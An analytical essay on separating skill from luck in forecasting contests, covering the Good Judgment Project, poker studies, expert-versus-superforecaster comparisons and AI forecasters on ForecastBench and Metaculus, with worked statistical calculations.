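The same difficulty affects the Good Judgment Project's experiments with training and teams. An improvement in scores could come from better judgement or from better choices about what to forecast and when.

In the project's first season, untrained people working alone had an average score of 0.20 in the middle two weeks of a question. Training in probability brought this down to 0.18, working in a team without training to 0.165, and the two together to 0.15. The benefits remained when Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within questions, and their check did not find that timing and updating accounted for them.

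Another check on timing is to compare forecasts from the same stage of a question. Teams did better in the first week, the middle two weeks and the last week of questions in both seasons. Training helped at all three stages in the first season, but in the second its benefit was statistically clear only in the middle weeks. Forecasting later therefore can't easily explain the teams' advantage, though differences in which questions people chose still might.

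In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the data with item response models that separate ability from such choices. In their best-fitting models, controlling for these other influences substantially reduced or eliminated the effects of training and teams on ability, and sometimes reversed them. They also found that strategic answering habits could distinguish superforecasters from others, which makes it harder to explain the superforecasters' success.

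Mellers argues in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are among the skills an accurate forecaster must have, so it makes no sense to remove them from the measure of ability.

Random assignment provides strong evidence that training and teams raised scores under the tournament's rules. If the training changed which questions people answered, that change was one of its effects, and adjusting for it can make useful training look worthless or even harmful. For example, training might teach people to skip questions they know nothing about. An untrained person who skips just as many may be unusually careful by nature, so comparing that person with an ordinary trained person could hide the benefit of training.

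But people can raise their scores under those rules without getting better at judging a given question at a given time. For example, teammates can tell each other which questions are about to resolve. This distinction matters more to an intelligence agency that gives its analysts a question and a deadline than to an organisation that lets volunteers forecast whatever they like and benefits when they choose well.

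Mellers proposes a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions within the same period, with training and teamwork varied as before. If the benefits of training and teamwork disappeared, they probably came from forecasters' choices about which questions to answer and when. If the benefits remained, those choices could not be the whole explanation. The experiment would not settle whether choosing well should count as forecasting skill, because that depends on what the forecasts are for.

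### Finding good forecasters in an hour

Newer tests are designed to identify skilled forecasters without a months-long tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a 2024 paper by Himmelstein and others, presents a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with a small set of real forecasting questions. The reasoning tasks measure abilities such as using base rates (how often similar events happen) and updating probabilities as new evidence arrives. These abilities predicted accuracy even after controlling for more traditional measures of intelligence. The reasoning tasks can be scored immediately, but the forecasting questions can't be scored until they resolve.

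The paper reports that the test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. This is far higher than any correlation in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Even a perfect measure of ability would not be expected to correlate this strongly with accuracy scores unless the scores had a reliability of at least 0.75 or the analysis statistically removed their noise. The 0.87 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.22 for the older tests, which is a correlation with noisy scores.

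Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile, compared with the quarter expected by chance. The test is therefore useful for narrowing down a field but not for picking individuals. If 20 of 1,000 people were superforecasters, about 13 of them would be among the top 250, so only about 5% of that group would be superforecasters. The paper also reports that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Either the test attracted unusually able people, or that level of accuracy is much less rare than the name "superforecaster" suggests.

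In a 2025 follow-up with 1,194 forecasters, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, built an item response model for the test's numerical questions. One question asked for the annual change in American food prices in May 2024. People answered by giving several values, such as one that they thought the true figure had a 25% chance of falling below. The model measures how far each value was from the outcome, in units of how much the quantity had varied in the past. It assumes that the spread of a person's errors is

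σᵢ / e^(aᵢθ),

where σᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ its discrimination and θ the person's ability. With a discrimination of 0.5, someone one unit above average has errors about 39% smaller than an average forecaster's.

The model includes a separate term for errors that forecasters share, such as when food prices move in a way nobody expected. This removes bad luck that affects everyone. Oddly, though, a person gets the highest possible ability estimate by matching the forecasts the model expects for each question, even if those forecasts were far from the outcome. Someone who correctly foresaw what almost everyone else missed would get a lower estimate. Even so, Setti and colleagues report that ability estimated in some rounds of the study was a good predictor of accuracy in other rounds.

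The Forecasting Proficiency Test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones, according to a post of the same name on the blog Telling the Future. The test may therefore work best for ruling people out when choosing forecasters.

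## Comparing experts named in advance with everyone else

If skill matters in a contest, people already known for their skill should do better than everyone else. A researcher can check this with the results of a single contest if the list of skilled people was made before it began. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, did this with the 2010 World Series of Poker, a summer of 57 tournaments in Las Vegas with 32,496 players. The legality of online poker in the United States depended on whether skill or luck dominates the game, and state courts had generally ruled on that question without statistics.

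### Six lists of skilled poker players

Complete lists of entrants first became available in 2010, so Levitt and Miles could count the losers' entry fees as well as the winners' prizes. The earlier study by Croson, Fishman and Pope covered only players who had reached the last 18 of a tournament, which can make a taste for risk look like skill. Players who take big risks go out early more often, but they have more chips when they do reach the last 18, so they tend to finish higher among them.

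Levitt and Miles classed players as highly skilled if they appeared on at least one of six lists, all based on information from before the 2010 series. This gave them 720 players, about 2% of the field. The 720 entered about 12 tournaments each, compared with two for everyone else, so the researchers compared returns on investment (prize money minus entry fees, divided by entry fees). Because the venue keeps part of the fees, the average return was −7.5%. If poker were pure luck, both groups should expect a return of about −7.5%.

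| Group | Players | Return, all 57 tournaments | Return without the Main Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLUFF* magazine's top 250 | 236 | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| PokerPages.com's top 250 | 220 | 29.0% | 14.2% |
| *Card Player* magazine's top 250 | 209 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| World Poker Tour ranking | 86 | 18.8% | 12.4% |
| Top 250 money winners of the 2009 World Series | 232 | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Winners of any earlier World Series tournament | 311 | −14.3% | −16.3% |
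| On at least one list | 720 | 30.5% | 9.8% |
| On no list | 31,776 | −15.6% | −13.8% |

If Levitt and Miles had waited until the 2010 series ended and called the 720 biggest winners skilled, that group would have shown large profits even if the game had been coin tossing. A list made before the series can't select players for their luck in it, because nobody yet knows who will be lucky. *The copier line*, an analysis of a forecasting leaderboard, applies the same principle when it distinguishes between two entrants whom others had named three weeks earlier and the best of 527 entries found by searching.

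Luck in earlier years helped some players make the lists. The top 250 money winners of 2009 won an average of $426,000 that year. Those who came back in 2010 won an average of about $66,000 and paid about $61,000 in entry fees. Much of that drop must be regression to the mean, but they still made a profit while the average player lost money.

### A few very large prizes

About 90% of the entrants in a tournament win nothing. In a typical tournament, the player in 200th place received about $2,700, the player in 100th place $3,000 and the winner $571,000. The Main Event, which ends the series, paid its winner nearly $9 million and accounted for 36% of all entry fees. A few results can therefore decide which group has the better return.

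Levitt and Miles therefore repeated the analysis without the Main Event. The skilled group still did better, but its total profit fell from nearly $11 million to about $2.9 million, so almost three-quarters of the profit came from one tournament. The players on the *BLUFF* list went from the best return of any group to barely breaking even. Anyone who had picked the best of the six lists after seeing the results would have been using those results to decide who was skilled, which the lists were supposed to prevent.

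The differences in returns seem less certain than Levitt and Miles suggest by calling them highly significant. If each player's winnings are independent, the paper's published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 22 percentage points for the 46-point gap, and about 12 for the 24-point gap without the Main Event. Both gaps are only about two standard errors, and the normal distribution is a poor approximation when a few prizes are so large.

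Counting successes is less sensitive to the largest prizes. After adjusting for the number of entrants, the skilled players were 12% more likely than the average entrant to win any prize and 19% more likely to reach the final table. They made 8,850 entries, so they would have won about 885 prizes by luck alone, with a standard deviation of about 28. They won about 106 more, a difference of nearly four standard deviations. This count probably understates their skill, because less skilled players are more likely to play cautiously just to last until the prizes begin.

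Levitt and Miles also compared pairs of skilled and unskilled players in which at least one had won a prize. The skilled player finished ahead 54.9% of the time. By the measure that Potter van Loon and colleagues used for online poker, skill decided about 10% of these comparisons and chance decided the rest. Levitt and Miles point out that the results are similar in baseball, which few people would call a game of chance. From 2007 on, major-league teams that had reached the playoffs the year before won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not. But a baseball team plays 162 games in a season, so small advantages have far more time to add up than they do over a dozen poker tournaments.

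The 311 earlier winners did about as badly as the players who weren't on any list. A single past win, often against hundreds of opponents, is weak evidence of skill, as it was in David Aldous's simulated forecasting tournaments.

### What a gap means, and what no gap means

When people labelled as experts in advance do better than everyone else, we can conclude that lasting differences between people affect the results and that the label picks out some of the better performers. Those differences may be in something other than ability.

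The gap also understates the effect of skill if the label is imperfect. Suppose that truly skilled people score *D* better than the rest on average, that a share *a* of the labelled group is truly skilled, and that a share *b* of everyone else is too. The expected gap between the two groups is then

(a − b) × D.

If 60% of the labelled group and 5% of the others are skilled, the measured gap between the groups will be only 55% of the true difference between skilled and unskilled people. Levitt and Miles therefore treat their result as a lower bound on the amount of skill in poker.

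A contest is harder to interpret when the labelled group does no better than everyone else. The results may be pure luck, the label may have little to do with skill, or there may be too little data to reveal a real difference.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* points out that studies with fewer questions per season may also identify top performers less reliably. The earlier estimate of reliability for a 35-question tournament among volunteers was 0.20. At that reliability, the top 2% in one year should score only 0.48 standard deviations above average the next year, compared with 1.57 at the Good Judgment Project's reliability of 0.65. Detecting the smaller gap takes nearly eleven times as much data.

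### Superforecasters against specialists

The best-known recent comparison of this kind in forecasting is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, some of which will take decades to resolve. By mid-2025, 38 had known outcomes.

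The superforecasters earned their label through a record of accurate forecasts, and the specialists through their knowledge of a subject. On these 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and the 57th percentile. The difference was not statistically significant.

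Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The 38 questions could therefore separate good forecasters from bad ones when the difference was large enough, which means the results were not pure luck. The gap between superforecasters and specialists may have been small because the two groups were about equally good.

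Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, though. One assumed that nothing would change and the other extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both algorithms do well on such questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. The median forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm, but not the trend algorithm.

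The two groups' averages were similar, but their results differed widely by subject. On four questions about AI benchmarks, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

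On both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which helped them on the AI questions but hurt them on the climate questions. With a different mix of the two among the 38 questions, either group might have come out clearly ahead.

### What 38 questions can rule out

The gap of 0.18 standard deviations could have been different if other people had taken part, or if events had turned out differently.

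The first kind of uncertainty depends on the number of people. If each group had 85 members, the standard error of the gap would be

√(1/85 + 1/85) = 0.15

standard deviations. The 95% interval would run from −0.12 to 0.48, so it would exclude an advantage of more than about half a standard deviation. For 80% power, the true gap would have to be at least 0.43. Smaller groups, such as specialists in a single field, would make the interval wider.

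Recruiting more people does not reduce the luck in how events turn out, because a surprising event affects everyone in a group who forecast the same way. The bound from the sample-size calculations, δ/√N, still applies if δ is the typical difference between the two groups' average forecasts. That difference was about 16 percentage points on the four AI questions. If it were ten points over all 38 questions, and the questions were independent, the difference between the groups' average Brier scores would have a standard deviation of at most 0.10/√38, or about 0.016.

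But the questions were related. If they fell into six equal groups by subject, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group, they would provide only about as much information as 15 independent questions.

| | If all 38 questions are independent | If they fall into six related groups |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval around the observed gap in Brier scores | ± 0.032 | ± 0.051 |
| True gap needed for 80% power | 0.045 | 0.073 |
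| Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.045 | 79% | 41% |

A gap of 0.045 separated superforecaster teams from trained ordinary teams in the middle weeks of questions in the Good Judgment Project's second season. On these assumptions, a tournament with 38 related questions would be more likely to miss a difference of that size than to detect it. The institute measures accuracy on its own scale, so the table is an illustration, not a reanalysis of the tournament.

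The institute also checked whether short-term accuracy correlated with people's estimates of long-term risks, to learn whose warnings to trust. All the correlations were close to zero. Noise in the accuracy scores would weaken any real correlation, because the expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability. If the reliability was 0.20, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13. With 169 people the standard error is about 0.08, so a correlation of that size could easily be missed. More questions will resolve in 2030.

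### Social scientists in a pandemic year

Credentials were a worse guide to accuracy in a larger test. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) invited social scientists to forecast 12 monthly series on trends in American society, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. In the first round, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the next 12 months, from May 2020. A sample of 802 members of the public made the same forecasts from the same data.

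The researchers divided each forecast's average error by the error, on past data, of a simple rule that predicts next month will be the same as this month. A score below 1 is better than the rule, but the comparison is harsh because the past data came from before the pandemic and the forecasts covered its first year. The scientists' average score was above 1 on nine of the 12 series.

Overall, the difference between the scientists and the public was not statistically significant. The scientists were significantly more accurate on four series: life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of bias about gender and careers. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are if the groups differ than if they don't. A value above 3 counts as substantial evidence of a difference, and a value below one third as substantial evidence of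 none.

| Series | Scientists' advantage, in standard deviations | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.55 | 22.7 |
| Gender–career bias, stated openly | 0.90 | 0.10 to 1.71 | 1.4 |
| Gender–career bias, measured indirectly | 0.88 | 0.09 to 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Political polarisation | 0.71 | −0.01 to 1.42 | 0.8 |
| Positive mood on social media | 0.54 | −0.18 to 1.26 | 0.12 |
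| Support for Republicans | 0.40 | −0.29 to 1.08 | 0.06 |

For positive mood, the Bayes factor of 0.12 means the results are about eight times as probable if there is no difference as if there is one. Yet the interval includes an advantage of more than one standard deviation for the scientists. Both results are possible because a Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the analyst expects if there is one. When the analyst allows for very large differences, a moderate one can look more like no difference. A low Bayes factor therefore does not exclude a moderate advantage, and the intervals show this study could not exclude one on most of the series.

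The estimates favour the scientists on 11 of the 12 series, by about half a standard deviation on average. These results are weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because many of the same teams forecast several series, and all the series covered the same country in the same unusual year. The scientists' forecasts had larger errors for the first six months than for the next six, although forecasts further ahead are normally worse. Many teams had forecast values close to the latest data, and many of the trends shifted suddenly and then moved back towards normal.

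Simple statistical methods were harder for the scientists to beat than the public was. The researchers compared the scientists' forecasts with the historical average, a random walk and a straight trend line. In the first round, the scientists beat all three on only one series, openly stated gender–career bias. In a second round, 120 teams had half a year of pandemic data when they forecast the six months from November 2020. They beat all three methods on five series, four of them about racial bias. The trend line was significantly more accurate than the scientists on polarisation.

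Despite these results, forecasting social trends may still involve some skill. On 11 of the 12 series, teams that did better in the first round also tended to do better in the second. The link was modest, however (a typical standardised coefficient of 0.26), and only one of the first round's top forecasters was among the second round's winners. Teams' accuracy in odd and even months of the first round was much more strongly correlated (0.88), but this is weak evidence of lasting ability. A team that forecast too high in June probably also did so in July, so most of the luck was common to both sets of months.

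"Social scientist" may be too broad a category to identify good forecasters. Teams did better if a member had published research on the topic or had entered forecasting competitions before, but each effect explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy or less, and the one for competition experience was only just significant (p = 0.049). The team's method mattered more. Teams that used the past data in their models were significantly more accurate than the public in the first round, while teams that relied on theory or intuition were not. The scientists' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

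Superforecasters and others chosen for their track record earned their label on the same kind of task as the contest. Comparing them with everyone else therefore tests whether good performance repeats, and if they do better, that is direct evidence that some people are consistently better. When experts are chosen for a credential that reflects, for example, knowledge of a subject, the comparison tests whether that knowledge helps. Even if it does not, some people may still be much better forecasters than others, whether or not they hold the credential.

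### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they were about 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The study usually cited for this claim did not compare those two groups. Such a comparison ought to be strong evidence, because both groups were named in advance.

In November 2013 David Ignatius, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, reported that the "top forecasters" in the tournament had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages. A member of the Good Judgment Project, whom Kokotajlo quotes, said instead that the project as a whole beat the analysts by "25 or 30 percent", and that the superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market by about the same margin.

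Later accounts usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and three colleagues. The study compared forecasts on 139 questions from the autumn of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. The analysts' prediction market, which ran on a classified network, had an average Brier score of 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores. With so many questions, luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

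In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb, Leech and Yagudin (2022) argue that much of the gap came from how each side combined its forecasts. The project's best method combined the latest forecasts of thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good past accuracy, relevant expertise and promising test results, then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' market had little trading and no such adjustments. Leech and Yagudin found that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that the simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse.

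Goldstein and his colleagues also chose the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results. They reply that several other methods came within 2% of it, so this choice can't account for much of the gap.

Leech and Yagudin also described the winning method as superforecasters at first. A reader objected that superforecasters had been only a small part of the pool. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, then confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their review. The confusion extended beyond journalists to the project's own researchers, whose 2017 paper had also described the study as a victory for superforecasters.

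Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler replied on behalf of Good Judgment. They acknowledge that imprecise language on the company's website added to the confusion, and that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also doubt that Ignatius relied on Goldstein's figures, because fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen the previous year's results, but they don't know.

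They do offer an indirect comparison. In the tournament's fourth year the superforecasters had their own prediction market, and on the same questions its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the method that had beaten the analysts a year earlier. If the market and the method were equally accurate, the superforecasters' market would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. Comparing one market with another would answer the objection about methods. But this inference depends on treating a non-significant difference as no difference, without an interval to show how large the difference could have been. It also depends on the fourth-year result holding for the third year's questions.

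It is also unclear whether the analysts' market represented intelligence analysts in general. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, notes that its participants volunteered and chose their own questions and timing. They may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. On the other hand, analysts tend to be specialists, and some may have forecast casually outside their field, such as a Horn of Africa specialist guessing the price of the rouble.

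Mandel's article responds to *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), which concluded that the prediction market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Such reports rarely state numerical probabilities, so five analysts gave their own forecasts on a question, then read the relevant report and estimated the probability it implied. The market's Brier score was 0.188, compared with 0.252 for the estimates from the reports.

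Mandel reanalysed the data and found that the five analysts' own first forecasts scored 0.194, almost the same as the market. Those forecasts strongly resembled the probabilities the analysts then attributed to the reports. Across the five analysts, the accuracy of their own forecasts and the accuracy of the probabilities they attributed to the reports had a correlation of 0.98. The study may therefore have measured the analysts' forecasting accuracy more than the accuracy of the reports.

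The 0.006 difference between the market and the five analysts is a null result. Mandel's figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.036 on either side of it, and the true interval is wider because the 258 forecasts concerned only 99 questions. Still, if five analysts working alone did about as well as the market, the market probably gained little from having many forecasters. That fits Leech and Yagudin's suspicion that a better way of combining the analysts' forecasts would have closed much of the gap.

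Direct comparisons between forecasters and experts are rare. Leech and Yagudin found only one that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that comparison, an unpublished extension of a study by Sell and colleagues, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Mandel suggests giving the same questions to the market and to analysts who work in the conventional way, and running separate trials to isolate each possible cause of a difference. To test the 30% claim, an organiser would have to name the superforecasters and the analysts in advance, give them the same questions at the same time, and combine both groups' forecasts by the same method.

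## Testing AI forecasters against people

AI systems now forecast the same events as people, so the same tests of skill and luck apply to them. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing AI systems with people and reported that the best language models were less accurate than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters' accuracy by July 2026.

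### Comparing forecasts made two years apart

ForecastBench contains only questions about events whose outcome nobody knows yet. A program generates its *dataset questions* from templates, using regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Its *market questions* come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like forecasting because they often need judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up data and working out base rates, which suits machines.

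ForecastBench entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint analysing the public ForecastBench data, describes an adjustment with a separate term for each question, much like the one in Himmelstein and colleagues' hierarchical model. With this adjustment, an entrant who scores 0.10 on questions where equally good rivals average 0.15 ranks above one who scores 0.08 on questions where such rivals average 0.09.

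The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, on 200 questions that no current model competed on. The institute therefore relies on a statistical extrapolation, which it says grows less reliable over time. The superforecasters' score also still reflects any luck they had in 2024. If they were unlucky, every later model has an easier target, however many new questions it answers. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the autumn of 2026.

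The leaderboard shows results as a Brier Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, says 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. These three points fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), under which one index point near 70 equals about 0.006 on the Brier scale.

Index values from different dates are not comparable. *The copier line* found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months even though their adjusted score had not changed. The benchmark's reference point for converting scores into index values had moved.

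### What "parity" means here

The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall in July 2026, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final probability.

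The institute resamples the questions at random, a method called the bootstrap, to judge whether the remaining gaps could be luck. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be about a 41% chance of the superforecasters leading by at least as much as they did. The chance is 15% and 16% for two xAI submissions and 14% for one from Google DeepMind.

None of these gaps is statistically significant, but the forecasters may still differ in skill. The 14% figure corresponds to Google DeepMind's system being about 1.1 standard errors behind, with a 95% interval from slightly ahead to three standard errors behind.

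A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares one model with the median of a crowd, and the median is usually more accurate than any single member. The median had the same advantage in the institute's tournament on existential risks. A single model that matches the superforecasters' median is therefore probably better than most individual superforecasters. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

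### Beating the price or copying it

ForecastBench shows entrants the current price of each market question, so a program could submit that price as its own forecast. *The copier line* calculates that such a program would get an index of 70.93 on market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 of the 527 entries examined did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better.

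Other people had singled out Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median beforehand, and both passed an ordinary test without the correction. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the price, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters' median was 0.0173 better, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354.

In July, Cassi's system became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Its lead on these figures is 0.0047. The two answered different questions, so combining the standard errors implied by their intervals gives a standard error of about 0.012 for the lead. Two equally good forecasters would finish at least 0.0047 apart about 70% of the time. The comparison also assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026.

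Subtracting the price's Brier score from everyone else's might seem a good way to stop copiers from ranking well. *Beyond Brier* explains why it doesn't work. A forecaster's advantage over the price on a question is

price's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score,

and the first term is the same for everyone. If all entrants answer the same questions, subtracting it changes the level of the leaderboard but not the order. If they answer different ones, the difficulty adjustment already removes it.

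A forecaster that copies market prices can also disguise the copying with little loss of accuracy. If it moves every price up or down by two percentage points at random, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0004, a difference that can take about 10,000 questions to detect. An organiser who wants to measure independent judgement has to hide the prices or use questions that no market covers.

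### Early leads on ForecastBench

New entries appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days. A preliminary leaderboard lists them once 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. In July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Until shortly before then, only Google DeepMind's "green-tree" had ranked above them.

Early leads like these can disappear. Questions that resolve within the same ten days often depend on the same events, such as a fall in share prices. If the 225 questions formed five equal groups with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 42 independent questions. Models that make similar forecasts would rise in the rankings together after a lucky week and fall back together. Seventeen submissions above the line are therefore much weaker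 evidence than 17 independent successes, and the top three all came from one company, Torchcast.

Entries that have just passed the superforecasters have, on average, been luckier than the rest, so their scores will probably regress somewhat toward the mean. The institute reports that the early results were robust in its own stability analysis, and it expects many of the 17 to stay ahead on dataset questions. That alone would not put them ahead overall, because the main leaderboard also counts market questions.

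### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by giving bots and people the same questions in the same season. Its *Pros* are forecasters it chose for their track record on the site. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions and ten Pros forecast 99 of them.

Before the comparison, Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the Pros did not answer and put the top ten in a team. Luck on the 99 questions that both groups answered therefore could not help a bot qualify. Metaculus gave less weight to qualifying questions that were related, but the same ten bots would have qualified without the weights. All 99 shared questions had full weight.

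For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happened, the bot team's score was

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

When the bots forecast 60% and the Pros forecast 70%, the bots score −15 if the event happens and +29 if it does not. Metaculus averages these paired scores and uses a t-test, which divides the average by its standard error, to check whether the result could be due to luck. Metaculus used the same method in 2025, and Wilson gives the result for the summer of 2026.

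| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, calculated from the p-value |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The differences among the first four seasons could be chance, and the questions also changed, since the 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions.

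The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, and it is still consistent with a Pro lead of more than six points. Even the spring comparison had 80% power only for a true gap of about five points. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 seasons the size of the spring one.

The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But counting wins favours whichever team leans further towards the likely outcome. Suppose events have a 90% chance of happening, and one team forecasts 95% and the other 90%. The first team wins nine questions out of ten but averages about two points worse because it loses heavily on the tenth. In the spring, the bots won many of their questions by larger margins than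 the Pros won theirs, which is why the average scores were so close.

Bots also rose in the individual rankings. All ten Pros beat every bot in the second quarter of 2025, nine did in the spring of 2026 and four in the summer. The top ten bots in the spring tournament averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so the winner was not clearly better than the other nine.

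The two teams worked under different conditions. In the spring, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could use later news. Bots could also exploit questions whose answer had to be a whole number by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which people could not easily do with the website's controls. This raised the bots' scores without requiring any foresight, and Metaculus converted such questions to another format when it noticed.

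### The first AI to win a Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup, held seasonally, is the site's most popular contest for people. On 5 September 2026, a bot built by Jeffrey Liang in Texas became the first AI to win it. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* mentions hundreds of entrants but does not give the number of questions or the winning margin.

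Those two numbers largely determine how strongly a first place indicates skill. If the cup had 50 questions and two contestants' forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, luck would typically change the gap between their average Brier scores by up to about 0.014. The winner would need a lead of about 0.03 to be clearly better than one rival chosen in advance. Liang's bot had hundreds of rivals, so it would need a larger lead to be clearly better than all of them.

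Three places in the top five are better evidence about AI systems as a group, but how much better depends on what share of the contestants were bots. If one in ten serious contestants was a bot and bots were no better than people, at least three bots would reach the top five less than 1% of the time. If half were bots, that would happen half the time. This calculation treats the bots' results as independent, although many bots probably make the same errors. In Metaculus's survey after its spring bot tournament, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who replied all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version.

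The cup gives the most points to contestants who stay closest to the right answer for longest, so constant attention helps. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. This thoroughness is a lasting advantage, but it is different from judging the same information better.

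The evidence on whether these placings repeat is mixed. When Liang's bot won the cup, it was also leading a separate Metaculus contest for AI systems with a $50,000 prize pool. If the questions were different, luck is a less likely explanation for its win. But Preseen came third in the spring cup and missed the top five in the summer. The next test is the Metaculus cup that ends on 1 January 2027.

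Even a repeat win would show ability only on similar questions. The human entrants may not be the world's best, and a four-month cup can't test forecasts several years ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election.

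### Running the same forecaster again

An AI forecaster can answer every question in a tournament, which removes the advantage that people get from choosing easy ones. It can also answer the same question repeatedly without remembering its earlier answers. If its probability varies from run to run with a standard deviation of *s*, that variation adds s² to its expected Brier score. Averaging *k* independent runs reduces this increase to s²/k. With a standard deviation of ten percentage points, five runs cut it from 0.01 to 0.002. Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and combine the answers. Repeated runs can't remove luck in how the event turns out, because every run is scored against the same outcome.

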